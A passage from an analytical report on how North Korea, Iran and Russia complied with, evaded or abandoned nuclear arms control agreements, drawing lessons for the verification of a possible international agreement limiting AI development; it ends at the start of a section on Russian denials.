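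Lawyers also dispute the reasons North Korea gave for withdrawing, which were American threats and the IAEA's resolutions against it. Critics doubt that a state can treat the exposure of its own violation as an extraordinary event, but Article X leaves that decision to the departing state and appoints no one to review it. DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026), an article prompted by Iranian lawmakers' threats to leave, points out that a state must notify the Security Council but does not need its approval.

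Other governments have never settled whether North Korea is still a member of the NPT. At NPT conferences since 2003, the chair has usually kept the country's nameplate aside so that delegates need not decide. Some UN documents still describe its status as uncertain, according to DW. The IAEA continues to call on Pyongyang to carry out its safeguards agreement, which legally lasts only while North Korea is a member. North Korean diplomats reply that the country "exists outside the NPT", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*.

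Because it is unclear whether the treaty still binds North Korea, other governments can keep demanding compliance, but this did not ensure that North Korea was penalized for leaving. The Security Council took no formal action over the withdrawal in 2003, and it imposed its first broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Several governments and scholars have since proposed stricter exit clauses.

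### Four more attempts

The two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia began the Six-Party Talks in August 2003. In a joint statement of September 2005, North Korea committed to abandoning its nuclear weapons and programmes and returning to the NPT at an early date. The others promised energy aid and agreed to discuss a light-water reactor "at an appropriate time". The same week, the US Treasury accused a bank in Macau of laundering money for North Korea, and about $25 million of North Korean money held there was soon frozen. North Korea boycotted the talks and tested its first nuclear device a year later.

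A follow-up deal in 2007 worked for a while. North Korea shut down Yongbyon and began disabling it in return for fuel oil, according to North Korean Economy Watch's *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*, and IAEA inspectors returned in July 2007. In June 2008 North Korea submitted a new plutonium declaration and blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras. The talks then failed over how to check the declaration. The United States wanted a written protocol that let inspectors take samples away for analysis, which both sides had known since 1992 could be revealing, and North Korea said it had never agreed to sampling. In April 2009, after a UN rebuke for a rocket launch, North Korea expelled the inspectors again, and they have not returned since.

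The next deal lasted a few weeks. On 29 February 2012 North Korea announced a moratorium on nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and enrichment at Yongbyon, and the United States announced 240,000 tonnes of food aid, but there was no joint text. In April North Korea used a rocket to launch a satellite. It said the moratorium did not cover satellite launches. American negotiators said they had explicitly warned that it did, and Washington cancelled the food aid. The management school would blame the drafting, though if the American account is right, North Korea knew how the United States would interpret the deal.

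At Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the Security Council lifted its main economic sanctions. Donald Trump wanted more in return for lifting them, including the dismantling of facilities elsewhere, and the two left without an agreement. Feng (2026), in *On North Korea's nukes, Donald Trump has set himself up for failure*, blames the American expectation of complete denuclearisation. The two sides also disagreed about how much sanctions relief dismantling Yongbyon justified, and they couldn't settle that without an agreed list of the other facilities.

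### Iraq, Libya and the sanctions panel

North Korean officials cite Iraq and Libya to explain why they will not disarm. In April 2003, weeks after the invasion of Iraq began, the foreign ministry argued that submitting to disarmament inspections leads to war instead of preventing it. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003 in return for better relations with the West. In March 2011, while NATO states were bombing Muammar Gaddafi's forces, the ministry described that bargain as a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. State media mentioned both Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi after North Korea's nuclear test of January 2016.

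Pyongyang's argument from the wars in Iraq and Libya is convenient for it, and the timing limits what the argument can explain. North Korea left the NPT two months before the invasion of Iraq and eight years before the war in Libya, and its enrichment work had begun even earlier. But the Libyan case probably makes any new promise of security less believable. It is a clear example of the commitment problem, because no American president in 2003 could have bound NATO governments in 2011.

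North Korea has also gained protection from the consequences of its earlier violations. From 2009 a UN panel of experts investigated how states and companies were evading the sanctions. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. Thirteen members of the Security Council voted in favour, China abstained, and the panel closed a month later. It had been reporting on suspected North Korean arms shipments to Russia for use in Ukraine, so the veto ended an inquiry into Russia's own conduct. Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, have set up a replacement outside the UN. The sanctions remain in force, as the *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026) stresses.

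### The programme and the talks in late 2026

North Korea has tested six nuclear devices. *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Federation of American Scientists estimate that the country has about 60 warheads. In June 2026 Kim visited a new enrichment plant and said that North Korea had more than doubled its capacity to make weapons-grade material over five years. VERTIC, a London verification group, estimates that the country's plants together could produce about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). That would be enough for about 13 bombs a year, using the IAEA's rule of thumb of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb.

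Plutonium production continues on a smaller scale. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) estimates that the latest separation campaign yielded four to six kilograms of plutonium. In November 2026 the IAEA reported that North Korea had built another extension to its original enrichment plant in about six weeks, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

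The United States and North Korea are not negotiating. Trump left Asia in November without meeting Kim (Euronews, *North Korea leader highlights security after Trump talks no-show*, 2026). On 4 December, after Kim's state visit to Beijing, Trump said the two would meet "pretty soon" (The Korea Herald, *Trump again hints at possibility of meeting N. Korean leader*, 2026). Kim's terms have hardened since Hanoi. ABC News reports that he wants Washington to drop its "hostile policy" and respect North Korea's status as a nuclear state before talks resume. Feng expects him to demand the lifting of sanctions next, and notes that official accounts of Kim's last three meetings with Xi Jinping have not mentioned denuclearisation.

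### Buying time or mutual default

Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, treat North Korea as a determined violator. They say Kim Jong Il believed his regime was at stake and sought compromise only temporarily and under military threat. They point out that Washington moved from threats to inducements once it had signed the Agreed Framework. They argue that North Korea used agreements to buy time. It collected oil while working on uranium enrichment, and it kept the spent fuel rods at hand so that it could extract their plutonium as soon as the deal broke down, which it did in 2003.

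Several of the American officials who negotiated and ran the framework see it differently. The plutonium freeze held for eight years, and the rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs, stayed sealed. The IAEA confirms that North Korea never resumed building the two larger reactors. North Korea might never have finished them, but if they had run as American officials feared, they would have produced enough plutonium in two years for about as many bombs as it is now thought to have. The United States, meanwhile, was late with the oil, years behind on the reactors and slow to normalise relations.

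The main question is when and why North Korea began enriching uranium. If it started before the United States fell behind on its commitments, the American default cannot have been the cause, though Pyongyang may have been insuring itself against a default it expected. Most accounts put the start in the mid or late 1990s, which is too imprecise to show which came first.

A second dispute is whether the United States and its partners should have stopped the oil shipments. They did so to punish cheating on enrichment, which they had no way to check, and lost the verifiable freeze on plutonium as a result. North Korea tested a bomb within four years, using plutonium from the programme that the deal had frozen. Defenders of the decision say the alternative was to keep supplying oil to a government that was breaking the deal.

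Both sides' failure to meet their commitments explains North Korea's plutonium record fairly well, but not its enrichment record, where it cheated in the area that inspectors were not watching. An AI agreement that monitored only large declared data centres would encourage the same behaviour.

### Joining, complying and being checked

One case cannot show how often revisionist states break agreements, especially when people study it because the agreement failed. Koch and colleagues anticipate the same objection to their own four cases and reply that arms control agreements that were never violated are rare. North Korea is also unusually isolated, and a few nuclear weapons do more to help its government survive than they would for most governments. The case is more useful for showing which parts of an agreement held and which failed.

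Despite its hostility to the international order, North Korea repeatedly signed nuclear agreements, usually in return for something specific such as reactors, oil or food. But its demands have grown from fuel to acceptance as a nuclear power, and it now has Russian and Chinese backing. Laura Rockwood, who helped negotiate the 1992 safeguards agreement, told NK News that North Korea might accept inspectors again as part of a "package deal" but was unlikely to invite them voluntarily. An AI agreement offered on its own would probably interest Pyongyang very little, unless it brought access to chips or some form of recognition.

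North Korea complied best where inspectors were present and oil deliveries continued. The parties postponed the question of how much plutonium North Korea already had and never resolved it. A limit on AI development would raise a similar problem from the start, because inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips a state had acquired before it joined. If negotiators left that count until later, the state could receive benefits for years while keeping an undeclared stock of chips.

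Inspections worked well at declared sites. In 1992 inspectors found a discrepancy involving a very small amount of plutonium because radioactive decay leaves evidence that a plant's operator cannot alter. Computer logs are easier to falsify, so inspectors in a data centre would need a record that the operator does not control.

Since 2009 the IAEA has had to rely on satellite images and published material. It followed the new Yongbyon building from the start of construction in December 2024 but could not see inside. In June 2026 North Korean state media published photographs of Kim walking between the centrifuges, and the IAEA identified the plant by comparing the photographs with satellite images of the building under construction.

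## Case history: Iran, the 2015 nuclear deal and inspections since

Unlike North Korea, Iran has stayed in the NPT since the treaty came into force in 1970. For many of those years it hid nuclear work from the IAEA. For about three and a half years it also kept to some of the tightest nuclear limits any government has accepted, while inspectors continuously checked its compliance.

### Concealment before the deal

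In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Building Natanz in secret did not in itself break Iran's safeguards agreement, because the rules Iran then followed required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived there.

The violations emerged when inspectors asked how Iran had learned to enrich uranium. By November 2003 they had established that Iran had imported 1.8 tonnes of uranium from China in 1991 without declaring it, and that from 1999 it had fed uranium into test centrifuges at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Iran at first denied the centrifuge tests and refitted the workshop before letting inspectors take samples, but they still found enriched particles. Detection therefore took about four years for the centrifuge tests and twelve for the imported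 uranium.

In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed a second enrichment plant, under a mountain at Fordow. Iran had told the IAEA about it a few days earlier, apparently because it had learned that Western intelligence agencies knew. Iran said the 180-day rule still applied. The IAEA replied that Iran had accepted a stricter rule in 2003 and could not drop it unilaterally.

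Iran insists that its nuclear programme is peaceful, but the IAEA and Western governments believe it ran an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that some of this work had continued after 2003, but found no credible sign of any after 2009.

From 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed increasingly heavy sanctions. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges at the start and about 19,000 by 2013. The sanctions may have led Iran to negotiate, but they did not stop its enrichment programme on their own.

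### How the JCPOA worked

The negotiators started from "breakout time", the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials estimated it at two to three months and wanted at least a year. Breakout time depends on how much uranium Iran has, how enriched it is and how many centrifuges Iran can use, so the deal capped all three.

A state that has enriched uranium to 60 per cent has done nearly all the work needed to reach weapons grade, which is 90 per cent. In natural uranium, about 7 atoms in every 1,000 are uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment removes the others. Ignoring losses, the number of other atoms left with those 7 falls from 993 to about 184 at 3.67 per cent enrichment, about 5 at 60 per cent and fewer than 1 at 90 per cent.

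The deal capped Iran's stockpile at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. That amount of gas contains 202.8 kg of uranium. At 3.67 per cent enrichment, about 7.4 kg of this is uranium-235, less than a third of the 25 kg the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. Even if Iran had further enriched its whole permitted stock, it would have needed more uranium to make one.

| | JCPOA limit | May 2019, a year after the US exit | June 2025, just before the strikes |
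|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment level | 3.67% until 2031 | Within the limit | 60% |
| Enriched uranium | 202.8 kg until 2031 | 174.1 kg | About 9,900 kg |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type until 2026, all at Natanz | Within the limit | Many more, including advanced types, at Natanz and Fordow |
| Inspection | Safeguards plus extra access | Extra access in force | Safeguards only, since February 2021 |

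Before receiving any major sanctions relief, Iran had to ship about 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia, put some 13,000 centrifuges into storage and fill the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. The IAEA confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had done so.

Inspectors gained daily access to Natanz and Fordow. They also monitored uranium from the mines onwards and watched the workshops that made centrifuge parts, because a secret enrichment plant would need a secret supply of both. Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, a stronger form of safeguards that lets inspectors visit places a state has not declared. If Iran resisted such a visit, the dispute could last at most 24 days. A commission of the eight participants would decide it by five votes, exactly the number held by the United States, its three European allies and the EU.

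Critics said 24 days gave Iran time to clean up. Defenders replied that uranium traces last much longer. Evidence from a warehouse at Turquzabad in Tehran later supported both arguments. Israel exposed the warehouse in September 2018, and Iran had months to clear it. Inspectors still found uranium particles there in early 2019, but whatever had left them was gone.

In return, the UN and the EU lifted their nuclear sanctions, and the United States suspended those that punished foreign companies for doing business with Iran. Iran regained access to tens of billions of dollars, and its oil exports roughly doubled within about a year. Many large banks still avoided Iran, partly because other American sanctions remained.

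The JCPOA had an unusual "snapback" procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran. Normally, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto new sanctions. Under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, if a participant complained of serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China had given up in advance their power to block the sanctions' return.

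The snapback covered only Iranian violations. If the United States stopped delivering sanctions relief, Iran's only real remedy was to reduce its own compliance. An AI agreement could copy this mechanism, for example by letting any chip supplier restore export controls on a violator. Its drafters would have to decide whether a state that kept the agreement but stopped receiving chips should have any remedy other than resuming the forbidden work.

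### The American exit and Iran's response

The IAEA reported every quarter on Iran's compliance. Before the United States left the deal, the agency found that Iran had twice exceeded the 130-tonne limit on heavy water, both times in 2016 and by less than a tonne. Iran corrected the excess each time and otherwise stayed within the main caps.

Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018. He objected that its limits would expire, that it did not cover missiles and that Iran had lied about its past weapons work. To support the last objection, he could cite an archive of weapons documents that Israeli agents had stolen from a Tehran warehouse that January. The archive was good evidence that Iran had hidden its earlier work, but it was not evidence that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits, and the IAEA continued to find that Iran was within them.

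By November 2018 the United States had restored its sanctions. Iran's oil exports fell from around 2.5 million barrels a day in spring 2018 to under half a million by late 2019. Britain, France and Germany set up a special channel for trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction. Even so, Iran stayed within the main limits for almost fourteen months after the United States left the deal. When it began to exceed them, it announced each step in advance and said it could reverse them all.

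| Date | Iranian step | Recent event |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeds the caps on stockpile and enrichment level | The US had ended its last waivers for buyers of Iranian oil |
| November 2019 | Resumes enrichment at Fordow | European relief had not arrived |
| January 2020 | Drops the cap on centrifuges | The US had killed General Qassem Soleimani two days earlier |
| January–February 2021 | Enriches to 20% and ends the extra inspections | Assassins had killed the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh |
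| April 2021 | Enriches to 60% | Saboteurs had damaged Natanz |
| June 2022 | Removes 27 cameras | The IAEA's board had censured Iran |

The sequence mostly fits Iran's account that it was responding to others. But the January 2020 step was due that week even without Soleimani's death, and the Biden administration was negotiating to rejoin the deal when Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Iran had little civilian use for such uranium, so its most likely motive was leverage, and perhaps the option of building a bomb.

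Those negotiations dragged on until the autumn of 2022. Iran wanted a guarantee that the next president would not leave the deal again, which Biden could not give. This was an unusually clear example of the commitment problem. Iran also wanted the IAEA to close its investigation of undeclared sites, which Western governments refused.

Gaps in monitoring proved harder to repair than breaches of the caps. From February 2021 the cameras in Iran's centrifuge workshops kept recording, but Iran withheld the footage, and in 2022 it removed the cameras. The IAEA later said it could no longer reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had made. A state can dilute surplus uranium in a few months, but inspectors cannot recover what they did not see. Davenport (2026), in *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step*, also points out that even complete dismantlement could not undo what Iran has learned about enrichment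 since 2018. A lapsed limit on AI development would have the same problem, since a state that trained a forbidden model during the lapse would keep both the model and the skill.

### The strikes of June 2025 and the return of UN sanctions

On 31 May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material at three sites as part of a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June its board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, the first such finding against Iran in almost twenty years.

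Iran responded the same day by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel started bombing that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States and Iran had been due to hold another round of nuclear talks on 15 June. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working.

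Within weeks Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. An anonymous Tehran analyst, writing for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, says the law bans new cameras, access for inspectors and reporting. Iran's Supreme National Security Council decides when the bans end, depending on the safety of nuclear sites and respect for what Iran considers its right to enrich uranium. The analyst adds that the suspension is harder for Iranian negotiators to trade away now that it is law.

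Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions in late August 2025. They offered to delay it if Iran resumed talks with Washington, met its safeguards obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a way to restart inspections, but the two sides described the unpublished text differently, and the Europeans objected that it set no dates for visiting the bombed sites. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) reports that only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted on 19 September to keep the sanctions lifted, five votes short of the required majority, so the resolution failed without a veto. The sanctions returned on 28 September, and Iran said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement.

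The snapback restored UN sanctions as designed, but it did not change Iran's conduct. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, called the restoration illegal, and Russia and China refuse to recognise it, which weakens enforcement. Iran had also already lost most of the deal's benefits by then. The threat would presumably have been stronger in 2017, when there was still sanctions relief to take away.

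### War and a sixty-day memorandum

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, once more during nuclear talks, and killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April, and on 17 June Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum of understanding.

Axios' *READ: Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) gives the memorandum's terms as an American official dictated them to reporters. Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire or develop nuclear weapons. Both governments agreed to settle what would happen to the enriched uranium, which would at minimum be diluted inside Iran under IAEA supervision. The United States committed to ending all US and UN sanctions on a schedule that the final deal would set. The two sides gave themselves 60 days to negotiate that deal, which would also cover future enrichment.

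Iran was to receive some of the benefits before the final deal. The United States was to permit oil sales at once, begin lifting its naval blockade and release frozen funds. Iran was to let commercial ships pass safely through the Strait of Hormuz, the oil route it had closed, and to clear mines there. Its only nuclear obligation until the final deal was to keep its programme as it was. The text mentioned an unspecified "executive mechanism" for monitoring but set no date for inspectors to return. Since the IAEA did not know where much of the uranium was, no outsider could have confirmed that the programme was unchanged.

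The United States and Iran disagreed about inspections within a week. Vice President JD Vance said talks about inspections would start immediately. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, mentioned an initial technical exchange with Iranian officials in Switzerland. But an Iranian diplomat said Iran had no plan to open the bombed sites before a final deal and practical steps to end sanctions, according to Xinhua's *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections* (2026).

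The ceasefire broke down about two weeks after the announcement. Washington blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and struck back, as Davenport recounts in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). She also notes that Trump had threatened to resume attacks unless Iran agreed to a deal, although the memorandum ruled out threats of force. The United States reimposed its blockade on 14 July.

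The memorandum lapsed on 17 August. Trump said Iran would not make the kind of deal he considered necessary, while Iran's foreign ministry said American violations had made the deadline obsolete. The title of MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026) is overstated, because Davenport describes two rounds of talks in June and early July. But those rounds dealt mostly with carrying out the memorandum, and Iran denied that they had covered nuclear details.

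In November the IAEA told its members that it still could not verify Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That is enough for about ten bombs by the 25 kg rule, if enriched further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they had not seen it for seventeen months. Davenport thinks most of the uranium is intact but buried in tunnels whose entrances the strikes blocked. The agency also said it did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

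The Associated Press reports that inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station since June 2025. Davenport wrote in October 2025 that they also had access to a research reactor in Tehran. By either account, they have not seen any of the most important sites.

The positions had moved little by early December. Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, had said in November that not a particle of enriched material would leave the country, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Will Not Allow Enriched Nuclear Material to Leave the Country* (2026). On 5 December The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens* described a proposal from the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, under which Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz and the United States would accept civilian enrichment. A day later Iran's mission in Vienna said that no binding instrument limits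 enrichment to 3 per cent, according to Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026). The NPT sets no such limit, but the restored Security Council resolutions forbid Iran to enrich at all. Iran treats those resolutions as void.

### Threatening to leave the NPT

Iranian politicians have threatened for years to leave the NPT. In March 2026 the lawmaker Malek Shariati introduced a bill to withdraw, and supporters wanted to rush it through. Flatoff (2026), in *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, notes that parliament was not meeting in person because of the war, and that the Guardian Council, which can veto legislation, would still have to review the bill. Meanwhile, Iran submitted five working papers to that spring's NPT review conference, which suggests that the government was not about to leave.

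Iran's threats to leave the NPT have continued. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate in Iran's ruling circles even as the prospect of another full-scale attack receded. On 23 November the head of a parliamentary committee said several bills to withdraw were ready and awaiting a decision from the leadership, according to *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti.

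Analysts who spoke to DW doubt that Iran will leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Shahin Modarres, a researcher at LUISS University in Rome, argues that Iran gains more by staying in and limiting inspections, because other governments then have to argue about compliance and guess at Iran's capabilities. Withdrawal would look like an open declaration of intent. Article X also requires three months' notice, which would give Israel and the United States time to decide whether to attack. Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, adds that leaving could complicate civilian nuclear cooperation, including Russia's work at Bushehr.

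This reasoning fits Iran's behaviour so far. It also suggests that counting withdrawals is a poor way to judge whether a treaty is working. Iran is still a member, but the inspectors who are supposed to check its compliance have lost track of its most dangerous material. An AI agreement could weaken in the same way if a member could turn inspectors away indefinitely and keep the benefits of membership.

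### The dispute over inspections

Iran argues that inspections are unsafe while it is under threat. It told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while Trump was publicly threatening to attack its nuclear sites. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and demanded that the agency keep what it learns confidential. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) quotes Iran's envoy in Vienna, Reza Najafi, as saying that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect.

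Western governments reply that safeguards are a legal duty for every NPT member without nuclear weapons, and that Iran cannot suspend them by passing a law. In a joint statement in November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevents access (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The IAEA takes a slightly softer line, accepting that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but saying that verification cannot wait (RFE/RL, *IAEA Urges Tehran To Engage On Iran's Nuclear Material*).

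The Western governments have the better legal case, but Iran's fear is reasonable, and it is close to the transparency–security trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's model. If an inspector confirmed which tunnel held the uranium and that information leaked, two recent attackers, both members of the IAEA, would know where to aim. No public evidence shows that inspectors' data guided the 2025 strikes, and both attackers have extensive intelligence of their own. Even without such evidence, Iran's leaders have reason to worry about a future leak.

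But an Iran secretly preparing a bomb would make the same argument. Its response to smaller steps might reveal more. The IAEA has suggested "technical and gradual measures", and Davenport proposes fixed deadlines for answering requests instead of access anywhere at any time. If Iran rejected even modest steps after a credible end to the threats, the innocent explanation would be much harder to believe.

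This fear should apply only partly to AI. Attackers can find a large data centre without an inspector's help. A hidden store of advanced chips is more like the uranium, because its owner can move it and its safety depends on secrecy.

### Payment, threats and compliance

A common reading of this history is that Iran complies when other governments reward it and do not threaten it. The best support comes from 2016 to 2018, when Iran received sanctions relief and kept to the caps. It exceeded them after the relief stopped. The interim deal of November 2013 also supports this reading, since Iran froze parts of its programme and disposed of its uranium enriched to 20 per cent in return for limited relief.

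The year after the American exit fits this pattern less well. Iran complied without receiving the expected benefits, probably because it hoped the Europeans would make up the loss, so the prospect of benefits seems to matter as well as their delivery. 2003 fits even less well. That autumn, months after American troops invaded Iraq, Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections, though it had received very little by then. US intelligence agencies later judged that it had also halted its weapons programme at that time because of international pressure. Threats may therefore have worked at least once, though since 2018 sabotage, assassinations and bombing have mostly been followed by more enrichment or less access for inspectors.

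The undeclared sites are the most serious evidence against the favourable reading. The IAEA concluded in 2025 that Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018. For more than two years of that period, Iran was receiving sanctions relief under the JCPOA and keeping to its caps. The items show that Iran hid things it had a duty to declare while receiving that relief, but they seem to have been left over from the old programme, so they do not show that it was still working on a bomb. Iran rejects the finding and says the IAEA closed the question of its past in 2015. Some of the leads came from documents Israel stole, but the IAEA found the uranium particles in its own samples.

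Inspection may explain Iran's behavior as much as sanctions relief does. While inspectors were at Natanz every day, Iran either stayed within the deal's limits or exceeded them openly. Its secret violations were all at places inspectors were not watching. One country's history cannot fully separate the two influences, but it suggests that sanctions relief affected whether Iran exceeded the limits and that inspection affected whether it could do so in secret.

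On this evidence, Iran might well keep a cap on declared computing power in exchange for chips or sanctions relief. It would be much less likely to give an honest account of its past military work on AI, so negotiators should avoid making the cap depend on one. They would also have to persuade Iran that the chips or sanctions relief would continue, which will be hard because the United States left the JCPOA and Iran has twice been attacked during negotiations.

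## Case history: Russia and the INF Treaty

The Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under the INF Treaty. Russia inherited the treaty and, according to the United States and its NATO allies, secretly built a new missile that the treaty banned. The parties verified each other's compliance, so no neutral body like the IAEA ruled on the accusation, but the public evidence for it is now strong.

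### Elimination and inspection, 1988–2001

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach most of Western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 new American missiles in Europe while negotiating limits on both sides' forces. Moscow was therefore offered the removal of a comparable threat, whereas North Korea and Iran were offered fuel or sanctions relief.

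The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, including 654 SS-20s, and the United States destroyed 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Both countries finished within three years of the treaty's entry into force in 1988.

Each side declared where its missiles were, and the other could inspect those places at short notice. Each could also keep a permanent watch on one of the other's missile factories. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes the thirty Americans who lived beside the factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every truck that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah.

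The ban had no end date, but the inspections ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided. After that, each side could check the other's compliance only with national technical means and spies. Either side could also call a meeting of the treaty's Special Verification Commission to discuss a complaint, but the commission did not meet between 2000 and 2016.

### How Russia hid the missile's range

The fullest public account of the violation is *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a statement Coats gave to reporters in November 2018. He said the Russian design bureau Novator had begun secret work on a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s.

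The treaty let both sides keep missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. To allow their development, it permitted test flights from land if the launcher was fixed and used only for tests. According to Coats, Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher but kept those flights under 500 km. Someone who saw only one set of flights could mistake the 9M729 for a naval missile or a short-range missile, either of which would have been legal. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile that it knew could fly to a banned range.

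The treaty did not permit this. It defined a cruise missile's range as the farthest it could fly before running out of fuel, so a short test flight did not make a long-range missile legal. The Americans had to establish that both sets of tests involved the same missile. Rose Gottemoeller, then a senior State Department official, told Congress in 2015 that Washington had known about the cruise missile tests in 2008 but had learned only later in the series that the missile was meant to be launched from the ground.

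Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that anyone developing a new missile of this class would need to fly it at banned ranges, so monitoring test flights could be enough to reveal a violation. It apparently was enough in the end, but the exemption for naval missiles allowed an innocent explanation for the long flights, which the United States needed years to rule out.

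Russia exploited another gap in the treaty's definitions, though the United States judged that this did not violate the treaty. The treaty defined a ballistic missile's range as the longest distance it had flown in testing. Russia flew the RS-26 about 5,800 km in 2012, just beyond the banned range, and then flew it twice to about 2,050 km. American officials had acknowledged to the Senate in 1988 that the treaty allowed this.

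### Eleven years from first test to exit

| Date | Event | Years since first reported test |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Russia starts testing the missile | 0 |
| Late 2011 | US officials tell Congress of their concerns | 3 |
| May 2013 | They raise the matter with Russia | 5 |
| July 2014 | Washington publicly accuses Russia | 6 |
| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile | 8 |
| December 2017 | Washington announces its first penalties | 9 |
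| August 2019 | The United States leaves the treaty | 11 |

The detection lag was about three years, if the briefings of late 2011 count as detection. The first real penalties came six years after those briefings, when the United States imposed economic measures on organisations involved in making the missile and began research on an American equivalent. It left the treaty nearly two years later.

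Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, which seems right as far as detection goes. Washington first told Congress about the missile five years before Russia deployed it, but failed to prevent the deployment. In the theory section's invented example, punishment began as soon as inspectors detected cheating. A violator that can expect several more years before anyone acts has much less reason to comply.

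In early 2014 two senators asked whether the Obama administration had kept quiet to protect the Senate's debate on New START. That could explain its silence until the Senate approved the treaty in December 2010, but not in the years afterwards. Another explanation is that the evidence accumulated slowly. The administration also wanted to coax Russia back into compliance. In December 2015 Gottemoeller argued that exposure was restraining Russia, which had not yet deployed the missile but did so a year later.

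Secrecy made the accusation less persuasive. The State Department's 2014 public report did not name the missile or give the date of the violation, so outside experts had to guess. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggested the Iskander-K, a launcher for shorter-range cruise missiles, but American officials later said they meant a different missile. According to The Diplomat (2018), the secretive way Russia ran the tests partly explains why the administration did not release conclusive evidence earlier.

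Publishing more was also risky. Coats said Russia kept demanding information to work out how the United States had detected the violation. This resembles the transparency–security trade-off, except that here the accuser had something to hide. As late as October 2018, NATO's secretary-general would say only that a violation was the "most plausible assessment". NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the American finding that December, more than four years after Washington had made it public. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The IAEA's own samples from North Korea and Iran support this argument, though neither government accepted the results.

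### Denials and counter-charges

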